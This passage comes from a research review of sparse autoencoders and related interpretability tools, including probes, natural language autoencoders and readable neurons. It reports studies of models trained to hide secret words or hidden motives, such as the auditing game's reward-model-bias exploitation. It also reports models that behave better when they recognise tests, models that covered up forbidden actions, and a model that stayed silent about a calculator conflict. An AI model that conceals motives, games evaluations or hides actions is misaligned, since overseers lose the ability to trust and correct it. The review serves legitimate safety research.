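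This result is limited because Jørgensen and Hansen started with latents and kept the ones that had a good match, whereas AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether a method can produce it. They showed that some latents steer well, but did not show that any given concept will have one. Their method also needs labelled data, and not needing it was the SAE's main advantage over simpler methods.

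A clear label does not guarantee good steering either. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by an automated interpretability score and by steering performance. The rank correlation was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-token probabilities. This improved steering by about 53% over the best previous selection method, but among the selected latents, interpretability no longer correlated with steering.

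SAEs have also had mixed results in unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove biology knowledge relevant to weapons from two small Gemma models. Setting a biology latent to zero did not work, but pushing it to negative values removed some of the knowledge with few side effects. Removing more topics required intervening on several latents at once, and the side effects were then similar to or larger than those of an existing finetuning method. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) later reported success with a version that intervenes on latents only under certain conditions.

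### Would a perfect SAE have won?

After DeepMind published its results, Marks objected that the test did not measure what SAEs were supposed to do. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier using a few of its latents might generalise no better than a linear probe. In his view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

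Marks also thought that people were drawing the wrong lesson from strong baselines. Using a linear probe only as a classifier, without studying its direction, is not interpretability. If such a probe beats SAEs, the task did not need interpretability, which counts against the whole field and not just SAEs. But a linear probe that exposes a flaw in a dataset is arguably serving as an interpretability tool, in which case the credit still goes to interpretability, though not to SAEs.

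Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, answered that this experiment was only one of his reasons. Several other practical tests had failed, SAEs had known defects such as missing features, and the few successes were niche or involved discovering things. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them. He would have been content with SAEs that came close to linear probes, but the large gap suggested to him that they had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad.

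Marks is right that the classifiers with few latents cannot show which of these is true, but his objection does not apply to the probes on reconstructions. A perfect SAE would rebuild every activation exactly, so a probe on its reconstruction would do as well as a probe on the original. The loss of 0.048 is therefore direct evidence that these SAEs missed information useful for the task. For someone who just wants to detect harmful requests, the cause hardly matters, because the linear probe performs better and takes less compute.

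Nanda's argument from many failures is strong, but the failures are less independent than they appear. He was an author of both the DeepMind study and the 113-task study, and these two and AxBench all relied mainly on the Gemma Scope SAEs. A weakness in that collection could have affected all three. However, Kantamneni and colleagues, who ran the 113-task study, got similar core results on Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from another group.

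There is also some evidence that probing is a reasonable way to judge SAEs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Those that matched the true features better also tended to do better at probing, with rank correlations between about 0.5 and 0.9 on tasks that involved features they had room to learn. In his audit, the 113-task test was the most reliable of the SAEBench metrics he checked, but it could barely separate similar SAEs. This makes it hard to say whether SAEs are improving. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from October 2023 to December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

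### Removing an unwanted cue

Marks preferred tests that depend partly on a person's understanding of the latents. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had introduced one, with a method called SHIFT. Suppose you train a classifier to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, but all the nurses in your data are women and all the professors are men. The classifier will learn gender along with profession, because nothing in the data separates the two. With SHIFT, a person inspects the latents the classifier relies on and switches off the ones about gender. In the paper, this made the classifier much less biased, without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

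A later critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, pointed out that the task is too easy. Biographies reveal gender through particular words, so you can simply delete those words before training. In one run, a classifier trained this way was 92.7% accurate on unbiased biographies, compared with 89% for one trained on unbiased data.

Marks accepted that this made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems. He still thought the general argument held, because some cues don't correspond to any list of words. For example, a model might give the answer it believes is correct, or the answer it thinks the *user* believes is correct. If the people training it can't tell these apart, they can't collect data that separates them, but they might still recognise the difference in the latents. One person replied that they doubted this would come up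 often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

SAEBench contains an automated version of this test, in which software switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted cue. It is one of the two metrics that Chanin advised against. On his artificial data, a dictionary made of the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When 50 or more latents were switched off, SAEs that matched the true features better tended to score lower. The automated version also leaves out the human judgement that SHIFT depends on, so a low score would be weak evidence that Marks is wrong.

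## How did research priorities change, and what are SAEs still used for?

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind published their probing results in March 2025 and decided to do less basic research on understanding and improving SAEs, at least for the moment, while keeping them as one tool among several. The probing results alone would not have led them to make this change, but other practical tests had gone badly too. They also suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, because the investment had made most sense when people hoped SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability.

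The team still expected SAEs to help with debugging mysterious failures, and was open to returning to them if someone made progress on the core problems. It advised researchers who stayed with SAEs to stop pursuing small gains in sparsity and reconstruction and to find out why SAEs fail on practical tasks. The team turned to other subjects, such as models that researchers had trained to deceive.

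### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) extended this decision about one tool into a general policy. The DeepMind team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It would first choose a problem that matters for making advanced AI safe, then measure its progress on a "proxy task", an objectively scored task that stands in for the real goal. A proxy task was worth using only if success on it would convince the team that it had got closer to that goal. The team would try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and linear probes, and design new ones only if those failed.

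Nanda and colleagues used SAEs as their example of what can go wrong without proxy tasks. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had judged their progress by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but the team could not tell what a lower error meant for anything they wanted to do. They learned far more from tasks like detecting harmful requests.

Their example of good practice was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this "evaluation awareness" from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues credit the steering vector for this result, though people sometimes cite the study as a success for SAEs. Anthropic later made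 similar vectors for Claude Opus 4.6 by subtracting activations on a control prompt from activations on a prompt about being tested. This method is close to difference-in-means, which beat SAEs at steering in AxBench.

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's study of the error floor, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that you sometimes can't tell from a model's behaviour which explanation of it is right, for instance when you suspect the model of scheming. Understanding the mechanism would settle the question, much as a debugger lets a programmer see what a few printed messages can't show. He also argued that future models may differ greatly from current ones, and that if you know why a safety method works, you have a better idea of when it will stop working.

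Gao's main evidence comes from new models trained to be interpretable, not from SAEs. Gao's team explained simple behaviours of these models using about half a dozen channels and neurons. In 2022, researchers had used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, but they were studying an existing language model. Gao acknowledged this difference and guessed that the technique could be extended to existing models.

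He also argued that ambitious research can have objective measures of progress. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and see whether the model still works. But on the strictest such tests, he wrote, every existing method scores exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. DeepMind's experience with reconstruction error shows that weaker measures can be uninformative.

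One commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that being certain of even one answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the goal is only to get more reliable partial answers, it is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic goal. A supporter of Gao's view argued that pragmatic methods have a weakness, because training models against an interpretability signal encourages them to evade it. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade. Both commenters wanted research on both approaches to continue.

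### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift. Its main goal had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote that over the previous year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

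Most of the reasons for the change concern what safety work now needs. Developers rely on reading a model's answers and written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

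Lindsey added that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic is starting to base its production monitors on tools that do this, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The difficulty of fully explaining a model is not specific to SAEs, so the announcement is weak evidence for either objection to them.

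### Turning activations into text

One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Kantamneni had led the 113-task study, and another member of the team, Marks, had defended SAEs against DeepMind's conclusions. Like an SAE, an NLA turns an activation into a description and then rebuilds the activation from it, but an NLA's description is a few paragraphs of English.

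The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation *z*. The second, the reconstructor, reads only *z* and produces a guess at the activation, *AR(z)*. Training aims to reduce the squared error:

$$L = \|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns directly from the error. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards explanations that lead to a smaller error. This training doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. In early runs without this step, some explanations became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving.

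After the first step, NLAs explained about 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80%, so NLAs, like SAEs, still leave some of the variance unexplained.

NLA explanations have nevertheless helped with discovery. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the team to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

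Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for cases where a model is aware it is being evaluated but doesn't say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the signs stayed level or became less common, as expected if they reflected real awareness. But the researchers counted a response if any of 50 sampled explanations mentioned a test. That rule is arbitrary, so the percentages are more useful for comparisons than as absolute rates.

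### Are the explanations true?

NLA explanations often contain false claims, such as quotations that do not appear in the text. Claims are more reliable when they describe the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recur over several tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even though reconstruction improved. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but claims about the model's reasoning are usually harder to check.

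Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that training rewards text for identifying an activation, which is different from describing it. A street address, for example, identifies a house without telling you what it looks like. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence for this, citing a test by Chalnev, who had independently developed a similar method. The explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. SAEs have a similar problem. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, they produced fairly good reconstructions even though most of their latents were wrong.

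Another worry is that the verbaliser and reconstructor might develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also checks for it by scoring explanations with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained alongside the verbaliser.

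The best test of explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is one with a known answer. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and applied an NLA to the difference, which revealed the word for most of the models. This is good evidence that the explanations can contain hidden information, but it doesn't show which of their other claims are reliable.

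In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to make the explanations easier to check. Their system reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model then answers questions using only the reconstruction. The system recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best existing method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. However, a reconstruction of a model's input is easier to verify than an account of its reasoning.

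### The auditing game

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, researchers train a hidden motive into a model, and an investigator wins by identifying it as the common cause of the model's odd behaviour. The researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

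Earlier AI investigators could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the altered model, but not with one trained on data that lacked the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have served as a complicated form of semantic search, which finds documents by their meaning. Ordinary search is a strong baseline. When investigators could search only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Adding an NLA did not help.

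Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the game without access to the training data, using an SAE and an NLA trained on generic text. According to Anthropic, investigators with the NLA won 12 to 15% of the time, while those without it won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had latents for individual oddities, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive behind them. This failure arguably counts more against SAEs than losing to a linear probe does, because SAEs were supposed to be good at discovery.

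The NLA result also has limits. Investigators with the NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already reflected the invented documents. A company auditing its own model could also start from a copy of it, but would not know which layer to examine. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias, and the output of NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. They had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The old rules had undervalued such evidence, but the change probably favours NLAs.

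### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. He re-examined the image model that had supplied the classic examples of polysemantic neurons, some of which he had helped to find. One famous neuron responded to both cats and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detected a V shape common to both.

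Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer had been easy to interpret. With the same size and training data but ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% were. When Cammarata made the model smaller, its neurons represented broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than combining unrelated ones. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, fitted in extra features by making them overlap.

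He also studied Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. A neuron's activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. His working standard is that a readable neuron has one main job, perhaps with small related offshoots. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". He accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations you include.

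*Towards Monosemanticity* found a median neuron score of 0, and the contrast may be partly because its test included weak activations. The paper also used a tiny model, so both results could be right.

Cammarata has good reason to discount weak activations if they hardly matter to the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this at Goodfire on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This supports Cammarata, but a small rise in loss can hide a larger drop in ability, as it can with SAE reconstructions.

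Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they tested. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with predictions based on its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They still found some neurons that were truly polysemantic.

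Responses to Cammarata's essay were mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. The November experiments partly address Potts's objection but not Hilton's, because a label for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. Readable neurons also would not replace every SAE, because many SAEs, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, describe the residual stream. This is the running total that layers read from and add to, and it is not made of neurons.

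Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The main percentages come from Goodfire's own audits, so independent replication would be especially valuable, and it is possible because the models' weights are public.

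### Where SAEs remain useful

One current use of SAEs is to check findings from less reliable tools. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had already worked out the answer and was relying on its own result. The team checked this with SAEs and found that a latent for numbers ending in 91 influenced the answer more than a latent for numbers ending in 92.

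SAEs suit this role because their encoders and decoders are simple, so they have less capacity than a language model to add made-up information. They also take much less compute to run. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so using one on every token of a long conversation is impractical.

The calculator study used an attribution graph, which links the latents active on a prompt by estimating how much each contributes to the others and to the answer. Some graphs use transcoders. Like SAEs, transcoders have a sparse dictionary, but they learn to predict a layer's output from its input, so their latents describe what the layer does.

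Anthropic is also still developing SAEs. In its *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour, which could help researchers choose features for steering. The June edition introduced "turn-averaged" SAEs, designed to describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of one token at a time. Anthropic asks readers to treat both results as preliminary.
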